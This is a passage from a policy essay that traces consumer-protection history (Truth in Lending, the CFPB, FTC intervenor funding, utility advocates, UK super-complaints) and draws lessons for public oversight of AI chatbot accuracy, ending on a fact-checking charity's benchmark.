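Paul Douglas, an economist before he became a senator, introduced a bill in 1960 to make every lender state the cost of a loan the same way. Banks, finance companies and retailers objected that the calculation was impractical, and the chairman of the Senate banking committee kept the bill from advancing. Massachusetts passed its own disclosure law in 1966, which made the objection harder to believe. The chairman lost a primary that year, and Douglas lost his seat. William Proxmire took up the bill, the Senate passed it 92 to 0 in 1967, and Leonor Sullivan strengthened it in the House.

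The law's main achievement was the annual percentage rate, a single number that lenders had to calculate by a common method. Surveys in the following decade found that borrowers became much more likely to know the rate they were paying. Because a borrower's loss was often too small to justify a lawsuit, Congress let those who sued successfully over a missing or wrong disclosure collect at least $100 plus attorney's fees, even if they had lost only a few dollars. Borrowers filed thousands of suits, lenders complained that trivial mistakes were costing them too much, and Congress simplified the requirements in 1980.

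Truth in Lending is probably the best precedent for requiring AI developers to publish error rates. Like lenders before the law, developers can choose the measure that makes them look best, and an honest company may lose customers by reporting a worse number. But a loan's cost can be calculated with arithmetic, and agreeing on a common method for counting an AI system's errors would be much harder. Even a good method would describe only the average answer, whereas the annual percentage rate describes the borrower's own loan.

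### The consumer bureau and its cuts

In 2007 Elizabeth Warren pointed out that regulators would never let a company sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of catching fire, but allowed mortgages with a one-in-five chance that a family would lose its home. She proposed an agency for financial products. The financial crisis made the idea politically possible the next year, because consumer groups could then argue that abusive loans had endangered the whole economy.

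Kastner's *Forging Legitimizing Coalitions* describes how more than 250 consumer, labor, civil rights and other groups formed Americans for Financial Reform in 2009. Treasury officials consulted consumer groups several times while drafting the financial reform bill, and a senior Treasury aide had come from one of those groups. A banking lobbyist complained to Kastner of being "cut out of the process." *The Power of Weak Interests in Financial Reforms* (Kastner 2016) concludes that weak groups can beat richer opponents if they form a broad coalition and find influential allies in and around Congress.

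A scandal then helped the bill through the Senate. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, told Grossmann (2026) how it happened. Senator Carl Levin's staff searched about two million emails from the investment bank Goldman Sachs and found employees using a vulgar phrase for a bad investment they were selling to clients. Levin read it out at a televised hearing in April 2010. Republicans still disliked the bill, but they didn't want to be seen defending Goldman Sachs, and within days they stopped blocking it.

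By its own count, the CFPB had obtained about $20 billion for consumers by the end of 2024. Congress had arranged for the Federal Reserve to fund it, so that opponents could not cut its budget every year. But in February 2025 the Trump administration's acting director told the staff to stop most of their work, and in July Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half. The administration also tried to fire most of the staff, and the court fight over this was unresolved at the end of the year. Culpepper expects companies to gradually weaken reforms that follow a scandal, and Wilson's typology suggests the same.

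### Legitimacy or organization

*Strength in Numbers* (Trumbull, 2012) argues that lawmakers need to justify what they do, so a group's main obstacle is persuading them that its aims are more legitimate than its opponents' aims. Activists do this by forming legitimacy coalitions with officials and firms around a story, such as protecting people from harm or giving them access to goods. Olson's readers often conclude that consumers lose because they can't organize, which Trumbull says misreads both the history and the logic of politics. His cases cover retail, credit, drugs and farming in several countries, and he finds that industry had less influence over European farm policy and American drug policy than people commonly think.

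The activist David Bollier (2013), in *The logic of collective action: The fall of an iconic theory?*, quotes Jonathan Rauch's summary of Trumbull's reasons why diffuse interests can gain political influence. The public trusts diffuse groups more because they seem less selfish, and people act on ideology as well as money. Officials can act for people who have not mobilized, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he started federal pensions before retired people thought of themselves as a group. Diffuse interests can also ally with concentrated ones, as consumers do when they side with exporters against tariffs.

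Most of the eight laws fit this account. Advertising agents could present their commercial interest as the public's, as could Heinz with ketchup. In 2009, banks had far more money than consumer groups, but Treasury officials gained credibility by listening to the groups and lost it by listening to banks.

In a 2013 review of Trumbull in *Political Science Quarterly*, Munger accepts that diffuse interests win more often than a simple model predicts, but objects that Olson never denied this and held only that large groups need something more than a shared interest. Munger also thinks Trumbull confuses Olson's argument with the Chicago economists' separate theory of regulatory capture. The cases support this objection, since none of the eight victories depended on a mass organization that people had joined for the purpose. They are therefore evidence against Stigler's capture theory more than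 against Olson.

Legitimacy also can't explain when consumers won protection. Wanting safe food was as respectable in 1890 as in 1906, and nobody in 1960 defended confusing borrowers about interest rates. In several cases the change was that opponents lost legitimacy, as General Motors did by hiring detectives and Goldman Sachs did through its emails. A group with a good cause may therefore have to wait until its opponents discredit themselves.

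Bollier adds that the internet has made it very easy for people with a common interest to find one another. That helps people who know they have the interest, but a user who doesn't know that an AI answer was wrong has no reason to look for others in the same position.

### How policy created consumers as a group

Government action can also come before the public organizes. Consumer groups multiplied in the late 1960s, though an attempt to found a national association had failed in the 1950s. Money alone can't explain the change, because unions and Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, already had money in the 1950s. Ron-El (2022) argues in *Mobilizing Consumers* that the new element was government policy. Politicians appointed consumer representatives, passed protective laws and spoke of consumers as people with rights, while antipoverty programs paid for some local organizing.

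A national magazine listed 30 consumer groups in 1967, most of them only a year or two old, and a 1976 White House directory listed nearly 450. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the directory counted campus branches of the same state organization separately, but the number of groups did grow. Helen Nelson, who had been California's consumer counsel, said in 1970 that the movement began because officials noticed the problem before local people did, and that it was "still looking for its grass roots."

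This reverses the order Olson's theory leads people to expect. A modest law on AI accuracy might create its own supporters by giving some organizations a job and users a right to defend. But a group that depends on official support can shrink when that support ends. Inflation, a revived business lobby and the election of Ronald Reagan reduced the consumer movement to a small network of advocacy groups, and Congress never approved the independent consumer agency that was the movement's main goal in the 1970s.

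Ron-El describes research by Mallory SoRelle, who argues that Truth in Lending and similar disclosure rules made borrowers less likely to act together. Such rules treat a bad loan as one person's poor choice, so people with complaints go to the lender rather than to their representatives. Published error rates for chatbots could have the same effect if people concluded that anyone misled had simply chosen the wrong product.

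### The cases that leave no record

A list of victories can't show how often diffuse interests win. When people never organize, there is no bill, hearing or archive for a historian to study, so the defeats that would best support Olson's argument are the hardest to find. Food safety, the table's first row, would have counted as a failure in any year from 1879 to 1905.

One documented defeat came in 1994, when Congress limited the FDA's power over dietary supplements after manufacturers, health-food stores and their customers campaigned together against tighter rules. They warned that regulators would take away people's vitamins. Sellers can now claim without FDA approval that a product supports some function of the body, if the label says the agency has not evaluated the claim. The campaign was also a legitimacy coalition by Trumbull's definition, and it won by appealing to people's access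 to supplements. It left consumers with a warning much like the ones under chatbots' answers, instead of FDA review of the claims.

Five of the eight victories followed deaths, financial losses or a public scandal. The other three, the laws about advertising and credit, did not, but each had an unusual ally instead. Publishers and advertising agents had a large commercial stake in the state laws, the FTC wanted back the power it had lost in a court case, and Douglas had kept up his campaign for years. An interest in accurate information that had no such ally would not appear in the table.

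Culpepper and his coauthor, Taeku Lee, reduce the bias by including scandals that did not lead to reform. They also ran survey experiments with nearly 70,000 respondents in six countries and found that reading news about a real corporate scandal made people more supportive of regulation. Stories about individual victims increased support about as much as stories that only described what the company had done, which surprised Lee, a former organizer. The experiments measured opinion, not legislation, so they can explain why a scandal creates an opportunity for reform but not how often anyone uses it.

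### How AI errors compare

Accuracy already has legitimacy as a cause, since no developer will argue that voters should get outdated registration deadlines. It also has possible policy entrepreneurs, such as the state attorneys general who criticized the FTC's exemption for hallucinations. And many AI errors concern what the Supreme Court in 1911 would have treated as plain fact. Officials can check a registration deadline, just as they could check the contents of a medicine bottle even when they could not judge whether the medicine worked.

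Campaigners for accurate AI usually lack somebody to blame. Most AI errors are closer to the road deaths of 1960 than to Elixir Sulfanilamide, because they are numerous and scattered, and people attribute them to something else. Most are also mistakes rather than misconduct, while a corporate scandal depends on a revelation that a company did something wrong. Lee's result is encouraging in one way, because campaigners who can't find the voters who lost a ballot could still persuade the public with evidence about a company. They would need evidence like the Goldman Sachs emails, such as messages in which managers decided not to fix an error they knew about.

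AI developers don't clearly have the motive that advertisers had in 1911. One careless chatbot may reduce trust in the others, but distrust has not yet stopped people from using AI. The businesses with the most to lose from inaccurate AI may be those that build on other companies' models, or publishers whose reporting is garbled by chatbots. Publishers led the 1911 campaign, but they were then selling the advertising whose credibility was in doubt. Their lawsuits against AI companies are mainly about copyright.

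Developers can also argue, as the supplement makers did, that regulation would reduce access to their products. A free chatbot gives medical information to people who can't easily see a doctor and might otherwise get no advice. If developers warned that an accuracy rule would make them refuse medical questions or charge for them, some patients' groups might side with them. Supporters could counter this argument better if the rule required developers to measure and publish errors instead of penalizing each wrong answer.

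Copeland and Kefauver had drafts and years of hearings behind them before disasters prompted Congress to act, but Congress has no comparable bill on the accuracy of AI answers. The deaths described in lawsuits against chatbot companies could move Congress to act, though these cases mostly concern sycophancy and children. The 1962 law offers some hope, since lawmakers shocked by an unsafe drug also required proof that drugs work. Congress could likewise add a rule on factual accuracy to a law about chatbots and suicide, if someone had already drafted the rule.

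## Evaluations: what happened when consumers were given a formal voice

If Congress passed a rule on AI accuracy, an agency would spend years working out the details with developers' lawyers, and by then most of the public would have lost interest. Since the 1970s, governments have tried to keep consumers involved at that stage by appointing or funding someone to speak for them. Law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes two ways of doing this in *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* (2013). A government can create a proxy advocate, an independent public office that argues for consumers before a regulator. Or it can give private consumer groups a formal role, an approach called tripartism, for instance by paying their costs or reserving seats for them on advisory panels.

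### Why a regulator might need a third party

*Tripartism* (1991), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, uses a game between a firm and the agency that regulates it. Each time they meet, the firm can comply in good faith or look for ways to evade the rules, and the agency can overlook minor violations or punish every one. In these invented payoffs, each side does best by exploiting the other's goodwill:

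| | Agency is lenient | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies in good faith** | Firm 3, agency 3 | Firm 0, agency 4 |
| **Firm evades** | Firm 4, agency 0 | Firm 2, agency 2 |

If they meet only once, the firm gains by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency gains by being strict whatever the firm does. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma. If they keep meeting, each can copy what the other did last time, and cooperation can last as long as

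δ > (T − R)/(T − P) and δ > (T − R)/(R − S)

T is the payoff from exploiting the other side (4), R is the payoff when both cooperate (3), P is the payoff when neither does (2), and S is the payoff from being exploited (0). δ is how much the next meeting matters compared with this one, allowing for the chance that there won't be a next one. With these numbers, δ has to be more than one-half.

Officials find it easier to cooperate with a firm if they deal with it for years and have discretion over how to treat it. But a firm can use those years to win officials over with friendship or the prospect of a job. The usual precautions against capture are to rotate staff, limit their discretion and have one agency cover many industries. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these precautions also discourage cooperation.

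Ayres and Braithwaite describe a captured agency as one that gives weight to the firm's payoff as well as its own. If the firm's payoff gets one-third of the weight, punishing a firm that complies in good faith is worth 2.7 to the agency (two-thirds of 4 plus one-third of 0) and leniency is worth 3, so the agency prefers leniency. It will still punish a firm that evades, because strictness is then worth 2 and leniency only 1.3. If the firm moves first, it can therefore safely comply, and both sides get 3 even if they never meet again. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite think some capture is desirable. But if the firm's payoff gets 60 percent of the weight, leniency toward an evasive firm is worth 2.4 to the agency and strictness only 2. The firm can then break the rules and collect 4, which harms the people the agency is meant to protect.

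A firm prefers an agency that tolerates evasion, and when only the firm and the agency are involved, nobody can stop the firm from trying to get one. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose giving a public interest group the same information as the agency, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same power to take the firm to court. If the group punishes evasion that the agency would have let pass, the firm's payoff from evading falls from 4 to 2, and it does better to comply.

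The group doesn't need to watch everything. In the early 1980s, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, where Braithwaite worked, had representatives on only about 50 of the committees writing product standards at a time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for drafts and minutes, so the committee knew the federation might join later. Somebody also has to choose the group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss proposals to have political parties name their preferred groups before an election, or to give each citizen a voucher to assign to a group.

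*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take the influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that giving such groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. The game supports part of this objection, because a group that attracts donors by picking fights might sue firms that had complied in good faith, and a firm that gets 0 for complying will go back to evading. But Wansley argues in *Virtuous Capture* that when powerful groups block a justified regulation, lawmakers may do best to strengthen groups that would profit from the regulation.

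Ayres and Braithwaite called their case purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it holds. Each program below gave consumers some, but not all, of the powers Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

| Program | Who paid | Who chose the advocate | Information and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenor funding at the FTC, from 1975 | Taxpayers, through the FTC's budget | FTC officials | Could call and question witnesses and argue before the commissioners |
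| Federal Consumer Protection Agency, proposed but never created | Taxpayers | The president, with the Senate's consent | Would have argued before other agencies and challenged them in court |
| Citizens Utility Board in Illinois, from 1983 | Members' contributions | Members, who elect the board | Can take part in rate cases with its own experts |
| State utility advocates, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s | Taxpayers or customers, through a fee on utility bills | Usually the governor or attorney general | Receive everything the utility files; can contest it and appeal |
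| Insurance consumer representatives | The regulators' association, for those who need help with expenses | The regulators' association | Can attend and speak at meetings, but not the closed ones |
| UK super-complaints, from 2002 | The consumer groups themselves | Government ministers | Can require a regulator to publish a reasoned reply within 90 days |

### Paying groups to take part at the FTC

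In 1975 Congress gave the FTC the power, which it had not asked for, to pay the costs of people taking part in its rulemaking. Applicants had to be unable to afford to take part and had to represent an interest that would otherwise not be adequately represented. By February 1979 the agency had authorized about $1.8 million for 17 proceedings, on subjects such as funerals, hearing aids and used cars. Boyer (1981) studied the program in *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings*, using agency files, interviews, hearings and a survey of witnesses.

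The money did little to change who testified. Consumers and consumer groups made up 15 percent of the witnesses at hearings before the 1975 law and 18 percent at the first nine hearings after it. Industry's share fell from 52 to 37 percent, but mostly because more experts and government officials testified. Only 6 percent of the witnesses Boyer surveyed expected a consumer group to cover their expenses, while 22 percent expected a trade association to.

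The consumer groups' lawyers made more difference. They often had more experience than the FTC's own lawyers, and they questioned witnesses on points that the agency's staff had missed. In the two proceedings that reached the commissioners during the study, seven consumer representatives argued in person alongside nine from industry. Boyer doubts that the groups could have found the money to master such long records without the program. The groups were much weaker in the early stages, when industry filed 104 of the 107 motions.

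None of this shows that the program changed any rules. Only one of the seven rules Boyer examined closely was final when data collection ended, and Boyer concluded there was no objective way to measure a participant's influence on the outcome.

The FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection often wrote the proposed rules and decided who got the money, with advice from a committee. About 65 percent of the money went to eight groups. Reason's *Kept Critics* (1981) reported congressional testimony showing that supporters of more regulation had received 95 percent of the money over one six-month period, and accused the agency of rewarding its friends.

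Boyer thought that the critics had overgeneralized. FTC officials replied that most recipients had opposed the staff's proposals in some way, and in several proceedings a new staff team recommended much weaker rules than the groups wanted. Congress had also created the program to offset industry's advantage, so there was little reason to expect an even division of the funds. But the agency could influence its critics in other ways, as when it refused to pay the Center for Auto Safety for a study of mobile homes because its own staff planned to cover the same issues. The center replied that it couldn't tell whether this was true without seeing the staff's evidence, and that Congress had not meant the agency to decide what its critics would say.

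The program also illustrated Olson's theory. The FTC authorized $83,511 for the National Hearing Aid Society, a trade group, which then couldn't use $34,364 of it because it had raised so much from its own members. Hearing-aid sellers had enough at stake to pay. Boyer notes that a strict test of financial need would therefore have excluded small retailers who feared that a rule would ruin them, while consumer groups would have passed easily. Such a test makes sense in theory, but it would have looked unfair.

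Boyer thought the law never settled whether it was meant to give the FTC better evidence or to involve more of the public. The agency preferred experienced groups, which made stronger arguments, but this exposed it to the charge of paying insiders. Funding many small groups would have cost more and probably weakened the case for consumers. Consumer groups were also few and small. Two that had repeatedly taken part told Boyer they would not do so again, partly because the work disrupted everything else they did.

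The program might have survived these problems if the FTC had stayed popular. In 1978 the agency proposed limiting television advertising of sugary foods on children's programs. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote that this would make the agency "a great national nanny," as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls. The FTC had authorized about $326,000 for participants in this proceeding, more than in any other. At a Senate hearing, John Danforth asked how much of the money went to people who told the commissioners they were "all wet." All seven of the groups the agency funded wanted some kind of action, though they disagreed about what kind.

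In 1980 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission's funding lapse, which briefly shut the agency down, and then passed a law that barred it from using unfairness as grounds for restricting children's advertising. The same law kept intervenor funding but limited each recipient to $75,000 per proceeding and $50,000 a year, and reserved a quarter of the money for small businesses. The program shrank in the 1980s, and Congress repealed it in 1994. Because consumer groups depended on the agency for this money, they suffered when its opponents punished it.

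### The agency Congress rejected

Ralph Nader and other consumer advocates wanted a representative independent of the regulators it argued with. Their proposed Consumer Protection Agency would have represented consumers before other federal agencies and sued those agencies if they ignored the evidence, but it would have had no power to make rules. The Senate and the House each passed versions in 1975, but President Ford threatened a veto. Jimmy Carter supported the idea, but the House rejected it 227 to 189 in February 1978, after intense lobbying by business groups that called it another layer of bureaucracy.

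Carter then gave the White House consumer adviser, Esther Peterson, more say over policies that affected consumers, according to Boyer. That was a much weaker substitute, because a president can ignore an adviser and the next president can drop the role.

The defeat is good evidence that an advocate for consumers in general is hard to create. The agency could have appeared in disputes over food, cars, banking and many other subjects, so almost every industry had a reason to oppose it. Consumers, by contrast, had no particular bill or product that they could expect it to improve. States were having more success at the time with advocates who dealt only with utilities.

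### Advocates in utility cases

An electric company with a local monopoly usually needs a state commission's permission to raise its prices. In a rate review, the commission decides which of the company's costs are reasonable, how much profit it may earn on its investment, and how to divide the total among households, shops and factories. Fuel costs rose sharply in the 1970s, and legislatures saw that individual customers could not realistically take part in these complicated proceedings, as a guide by the National Council on Electricity Policy explains. By 2007, 33 states had created publicly funded advocates to represent them.

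In 2009, an advocate's office typically had 10 to 15 employees and an annual budget of $1 million to $2 million. The governor appointed its head in 15 states, and the attorney general did in seven. The advocate receives everything the utility files with the commission, can present its own experts, and can appeal to the courts. It has no vote, and the commission doesn't have to agree with it. But the commission must give reasons based on the evidence, and a court can overturn a decision that lacks them, so an advocate with good evidence can affect the outcome.

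The Citizens Utility Board in Illinois, a nonprofit that the legislature created, works similarly. In 2006 it hired an expert to argue that Commonwealth Edison's request for an 11 percent return on its shareholders' investment was too high. The commission allowed 10.045 percent, less than the 10.19 percent its own staff had recommended. The board relies on contributions from members. Illinois at first made utilities include its appeals in their billing envelopes, which reached customers at almost no cost. But in 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled in a California case that a state could not force a utility to carry a consumer group's message, and the board had to use state government mailings instead.

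Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, tested whether public advocates make a difference in general. They compared 1,349 rate reviews of 186 electric utilities between 1980 and 2007, taking into account interest rates, fuel costs, state politics and lasting differences between states. They found that:

- Utilities were 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in any given year if the state had an advocate. The average chance was 28 percent.
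- Commissions allowed a return on shareholders' investment about 0.45 percentage points lower. This cost the average utility $7.9 million a year, or 3.7 percent of its operating income, and saved the average household $6.12.
- Household prices were lower compared with what businesses paid, which saved the average household a further $42 a year.

The savings from lower returns are small for each household but large compared with an advocate's budget, as one would expect if a diffuse interest had gone unrepresented. But these savings are a transfer from shareholders, and the study did not examine whether lower profits led to less investment or more power cuts. The drop in rate reviews could be good or bad for customers. Fremeth and colleagues think utilities control their costs better when they expect opposition, but a utility whose costs have fallen can also keep the savings by avoiding a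 review.

Most of the benefit to households came at the expense of other customers. Legislatures usually tell advocates to represent every type of customer, but the advocates' heads owe their jobs to elected politicians, and households have the votes. Without a public advocate, large businesses can have the advantage instead, as in Ontario, where large industrial and commercial users dominated consumer representation in 2016, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016).

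States that create advocates differ from those that don't, which makes the effect hard to isolate. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) found that Democratic governments were more likely to create these offices when they were unsure of being reelected, apparently to protect their supporters from whoever came next. Such governments may have favored consumers in other ways too. Because the later study compared each state with itself over time, the estimate for returns depends mainly on the 16 states that created advocates after 1980. The $42 figure depends on only three states, and Fremeth and colleagues advise caution about it.

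They also predicted which states would have an advocate from whether the state had an ombudsman, an office that investigates complaints against the state government but does not take part in rate cases. This raised the estimated reduction in returns from 0.45 to 0.83 points. But they chose ombudsmen as a sign that a state favors consumers, and such a state might also appoint commissioners who set lower returns with or without an advocate. The evidence that advocates reduce returns and shift costs away from households is fairly good, but the evidence on the size of these effects is much weaker.

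Advocates' work has since become harder to measure. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that advocates must now also attend working groups, task forces and legislative hearings, where there is often no single number to contest. Jacobs (2024) concludes from the history of energy regulation that modest efforts to involve the public can succeed, but more ambitious ones generally falter because they conflict with other goals such as expertise and effectiveness. The FTC faced the same conflict when it chose between experienced lawyers and local groups.

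### Insurance and the $120,000 budget

US states regulate insurance separately but coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model laws for them to adopt. The NAIC selects consumer representatives to take part in its meetings and pays the expenses of those who need it, while others decline the money to stay independent (ThinkAdvisor, 2015). These representatives can represent a range of interests. In 2009, one worked for the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, an industry-supported group (Insurance Journal, *Consumer Advisors See Pros and Cons to Internet*, 2009).

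That year Birny Birnbaum, one of the best-known representatives, announced that he would not apply for another funded term. He told the association that its whole budget for consumer participation was $120,000, less than one industry lobbyist's salary, while insurers sent more than a thousand people to its meetings, many of them former regulators. Most consumer representatives were volunteers. Schwarcz, who was one of them, said they had other jobs and could do little between meetings, according to PropertyCasualty360. Much of the important work happens between meetings. Birnbaum also complained that regulators were holding more private meetings, including one on life insurers' request for looser financial requirements.

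Consumer representatives had some influence on the agenda. Schwarcz (2011) told a Senate committee that the association had recently begun to work on better disclosure for home and car insurance, after years of pressure from consumers, but had refused to publish data on how insurers treated customers or on where property insurance was hard to get or afford. Without such data, representatives have to argue from anecdotes against companies that have the figures. This evidence is much weaker than the utility studies, because Schwarcz was describing a program he had taken part in and nobody has compared it statistically with a system that lacks consumer representatives.

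Birnbaum proposed charging 50 cents on each insurance policy to pay for a public advocate. Texas has had an Office of Public Insurance Counsel since 1987. A small charge on policies funds the office, and the governor appoints its head. Birnbaum also proposed letting a membership group send leaflets with insurance policies, as Illinois had done with utility bills. An editorial in PropertyCasualty360 was sympathetic but asked whom such an advocate would answer to, since the most common complaint about existing consumer representatives was that nobody had elected them.

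According to Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Schwarcz thinks that for consumer programs to work, the representatives need a shared purpose and their organizations need both legitimacy and expertise. State utility advocates come closest to meeting these conditions, since they have professional staff, a legal mandate and, usually, one goal.

### Super-complaints in the United Kingdom

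Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, consumer groups approved by ministers can file a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to be significantly harming consumers. The competition authority must publish a reply within 90 days, stating what it will do and why, but it does not have to take the group's side.

The groups pay for their own research. Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with legal and money problems, gets much of its funding from the government and can see patterns in the cases people bring to it. Which?, a consumer association, sells product reviews to subscribers. Olson would call the reviews a selective incentive, since people join to get them and the campaigning is a by-product.

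Several complaints led to new rules. In 2005 Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which lenders sold to borrowers who often didn't need it or couldn't claim on it. After two investigations, the authorities barred lenders from selling the insurance within a week of making the loan. In 2011 Which? complained about the fees that airlines and others added for paying by card, and the government later banned excessive ones. In 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones, and since 2022 home and car insurers have had to offer existing customers a renewal price no higher than a new customer would pay.

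A 2015 complaint from Which? dealt more directly with accuracy, arguing that supermarkets misled shoppers with confusing special offers. The authority found some offers that could mislead people but concluded that the problem was not widespread, and it recommended clearer rules instead of broad enforcement. Which? didn't get everything it wanted, but the complaint was useful because it got the question investigated in public.

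These cases show that the procedure can work, but not how often it changes an outcome. Groups file few complaints and pick strong ones, and regulators might have acted on some of them anyway. Insurers' treatment of loyal customers, for example, was already attracting criticism. There is no good comparison group, because the procedure covers the whole country.

### Why accuracy is harder than prices

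Under Arkansas law, the state's utility advocate must seek rates at "the lowest reasonable level." The advocate can do that without asking customers what they want. Nearly all AI users want accurate answers, but they disagree about which answers are accurate. An advocate who pressed a developer to change what its chatbot wrote about vaccines, gender or a disputed election would oppose many of the people the office was supposed to represent.

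The FTC avoided a dispute of this kind in 2004, when activists asked it to act against Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced." FTC chairman Timothy Muris declined because the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself, a job he thought the First Amendment left to the public. Techdirt cites the decision as an argument against the agency's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy.

Disagreement would also make the choice of advocate more important. A new governor may appoint a more or less energetic utility advocate, but either will probably argue for lower bills. An accuracy advocate appointed after an election could have a completely different idea of which errors are serious. The FTC was accused of funding its friends in the 1970s, and a similar charge would be more damaging if the friends were helping to decide which political claims a chatbot should treat as false.

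People who agree on the facts may still want different things from a chatbot. A patient with a good doctor might prefer one that refuses more medical questions, while someone who can't afford a doctor might accept a higher risk of error to get an answer. Utility advocates face a milder version of this problem when savings for households come at the expense of businesses. The groups the FTC funded to address children's advertising could not agree on a remedy.

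Utility advocates also benefit from a process that has no equivalent for AI. A utility that wants higher prices has to disclose its finances, and the commission has to make a decision that a court can review. In the United States, no regulator sets a permitted error rate for general-purpose chatbots, so an accuracy advocate would have no regular hearing to attend and no right to developers' test results. A group with something like the UK's power to complain could at least start an inquiry, but a regulator without those results would have little evidence for its reply.

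An accuracy advocate's effect is also harder to measure. Researchers can compare allowed returns across hundreds of rate reviews because commissions record them in a standard form, whereas estimates of chatbots' error rates vary widely with the questions asked and how the answers are scored. A legislature would need someone to ask chatbots the same kinds of questions and score the answers the same way for years before it could judge whether its advocate was worth the money.

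Some questions, such as when a state's registration deadline is, fall outside the disagreement about truth, and people of any party are worse off if a chatbot answers them incorrectly. An advocate limited to such questions could have the shared purpose that Schwarcz considers necessary. But someone would have to choose the questions, and groups that disagree about vaccines would also disagree about whether vaccine questions were settled.

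## Proposals and trials: giving the public a voice on AI accuracy

Since 2021, researchers, charities, legislators and AI developers have proposed or tried several ways to give the public a voice on AI accuracy. The record of earlier consumer advocates suggests asking who pays for each one, who appoints it, what information it can access and what actions it can start. Each also needs a safeguard against a political party or company using it to define truth, since its subject is accuracy.

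| Design | Who pays | Who appoints | What it can see | What it can set in motion | What limits its use to define truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiers and adjudicators, proposed in 2021 | Left open | Left open | Whole systems before release, and records of their statements afterward | Loss of a certificate, or penalties | Room for unconventional views and for reversing old rulings |
| A fact-checking charity's benchmark | Foundations, donors and, in the past, technology companies | The charity itself | Only the answers that any user could get | Publicity | Published questions and reference answers |
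| The EU's advisory forum and scientific panel | EU taxpayers | The European Commission | Some company documents, if the Commission agrees | Advice, and alerts about serious risks | Neither body rules on individual answers |
| Auditors under a US accord | Developers | Developers | What developers let them see | A review by the developer's own board | Little, though the audits are about safety |
| A chatbot liability bill | Plaintiffs, their lawyers and state governments | Nobody; injured people and officials choose cases | Evidence that courts make companies hand over | Damages and court orders | Judges and juries decide one case at a time |
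| Citizens' panels | Mostly developers so far | Organizers, by sampling the public | Briefings and example answers | Recommendations | In some trials, a rule that opposing groups must agree |
| Competing private certifiers | Probably developers | Developers choose among bodies the government has authorized | What each certifier requires | Loss of legal protection | Several certifiers with different approaches |

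### Certifiers and adjudicators

Evans and colleagues proposed a standard that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which suits a harm that its victims rarely notice. They considered a rule against damaging falsehoods, but a regulator would then have to trace events well beyond the statement itself. Such a rule would also miss people who never realized that an AI had misled them, like the voter who blamed the county. To enforce the negligence standard, someone would only have to find the wrong date and show that the system should have recognized it as unreliable, without having to find the voter.

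Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of body that could enforce the standard. Certifiers would assess a whole system before its release. They would need full access to it, a sound way to measure its truthfulness, and a guarantee that the company would release the system they had assessed. Adjudicators would judge particular statements after someone challenged them. They would need records of what the system had stated and in what context, the capacity to handle many cases, and the power to punish violations.

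Adjudicators handle ordinary errors poorly because people don't challenge statements they believe. A business that loses customers over a false claim would bring a case, but a voter who read an outdated rule about ballot envelopes and voted successfully would not. Certifiers don't depend on complaints, but developers update chatbots so often that a certificate may soon describe a system nobody uses. Evans and colleagues suggest that other organizations could also try to get released systems to state falsehoods, then publish the results, much as consumer groups test products.

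Certification could be optional, with developers displaying a certificate to attract customers. That would work best for banks and hospitals, which already look for accuracy when they buy. It could also be mandatory within a limited area, such as an app store whose owner admits only certified systems. Most users would then benefit without knowing the certificate existed. This would avoid the problem of rational ignorance but leave the app store's owner in charge of the standard.

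Evans and colleagues also predicted who would oppose high standards. Some companies would object because they expected rivals to adapt more easily. Industries whose claims are hard to verify would have more trouble than, for example, a carmaker stating its cars' fuel consumption. Some people might object that AI systems could no longer assert their sincere beliefs, such as a confident claim about whether God exists. A party in power might not want AI to tell the truth about its scandals, and a corporation might not want it to tell the truth about its environmental record. Any of these opponents would have reason to present their interest as a matter of principle and to try to undermine public trust in the standards.

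The forecast fits Olson's theory well, because nearly everyone on that list has something specific to lose, while the whole public would gain. Evans and colleagues anticipated the free-speech objections to the FTC's 2026 proposal. They also thought support might come from powerful people who would accept limits on their own AI systems to bind their opponents.

To prevent capture, Evans and colleagues would aim the rules only at egregious falsehoods, let AI systems propose unconventional theories, and avoid tying adjudicators closely to precedent. That last safeguard could let adjudicators correct mistakes, but it could also let new appointees reverse sound rulings that a new government dislikes. Evans and colleagues suggest having more than one standard, including a strict one for systems that mostly avoid controversy. They also want experiments in narrow areas before anyone builds a large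 system. Questions with official answers would be an obvious place to start.

### A public benchmark

The British charity Full Fact, which checks claims by politicians and the media, has begun the kind of independent testing that Evans and colleagues had in mind. In an August 2026 trial, Full Fact (2026) asked several AI models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some models repeated the misinformation even after the charity had published articles correcting it. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* then set out a larger project, the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, which the charity promised to make auditable and publish in full.

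For ten weeks, Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. They scored the answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they hand-annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

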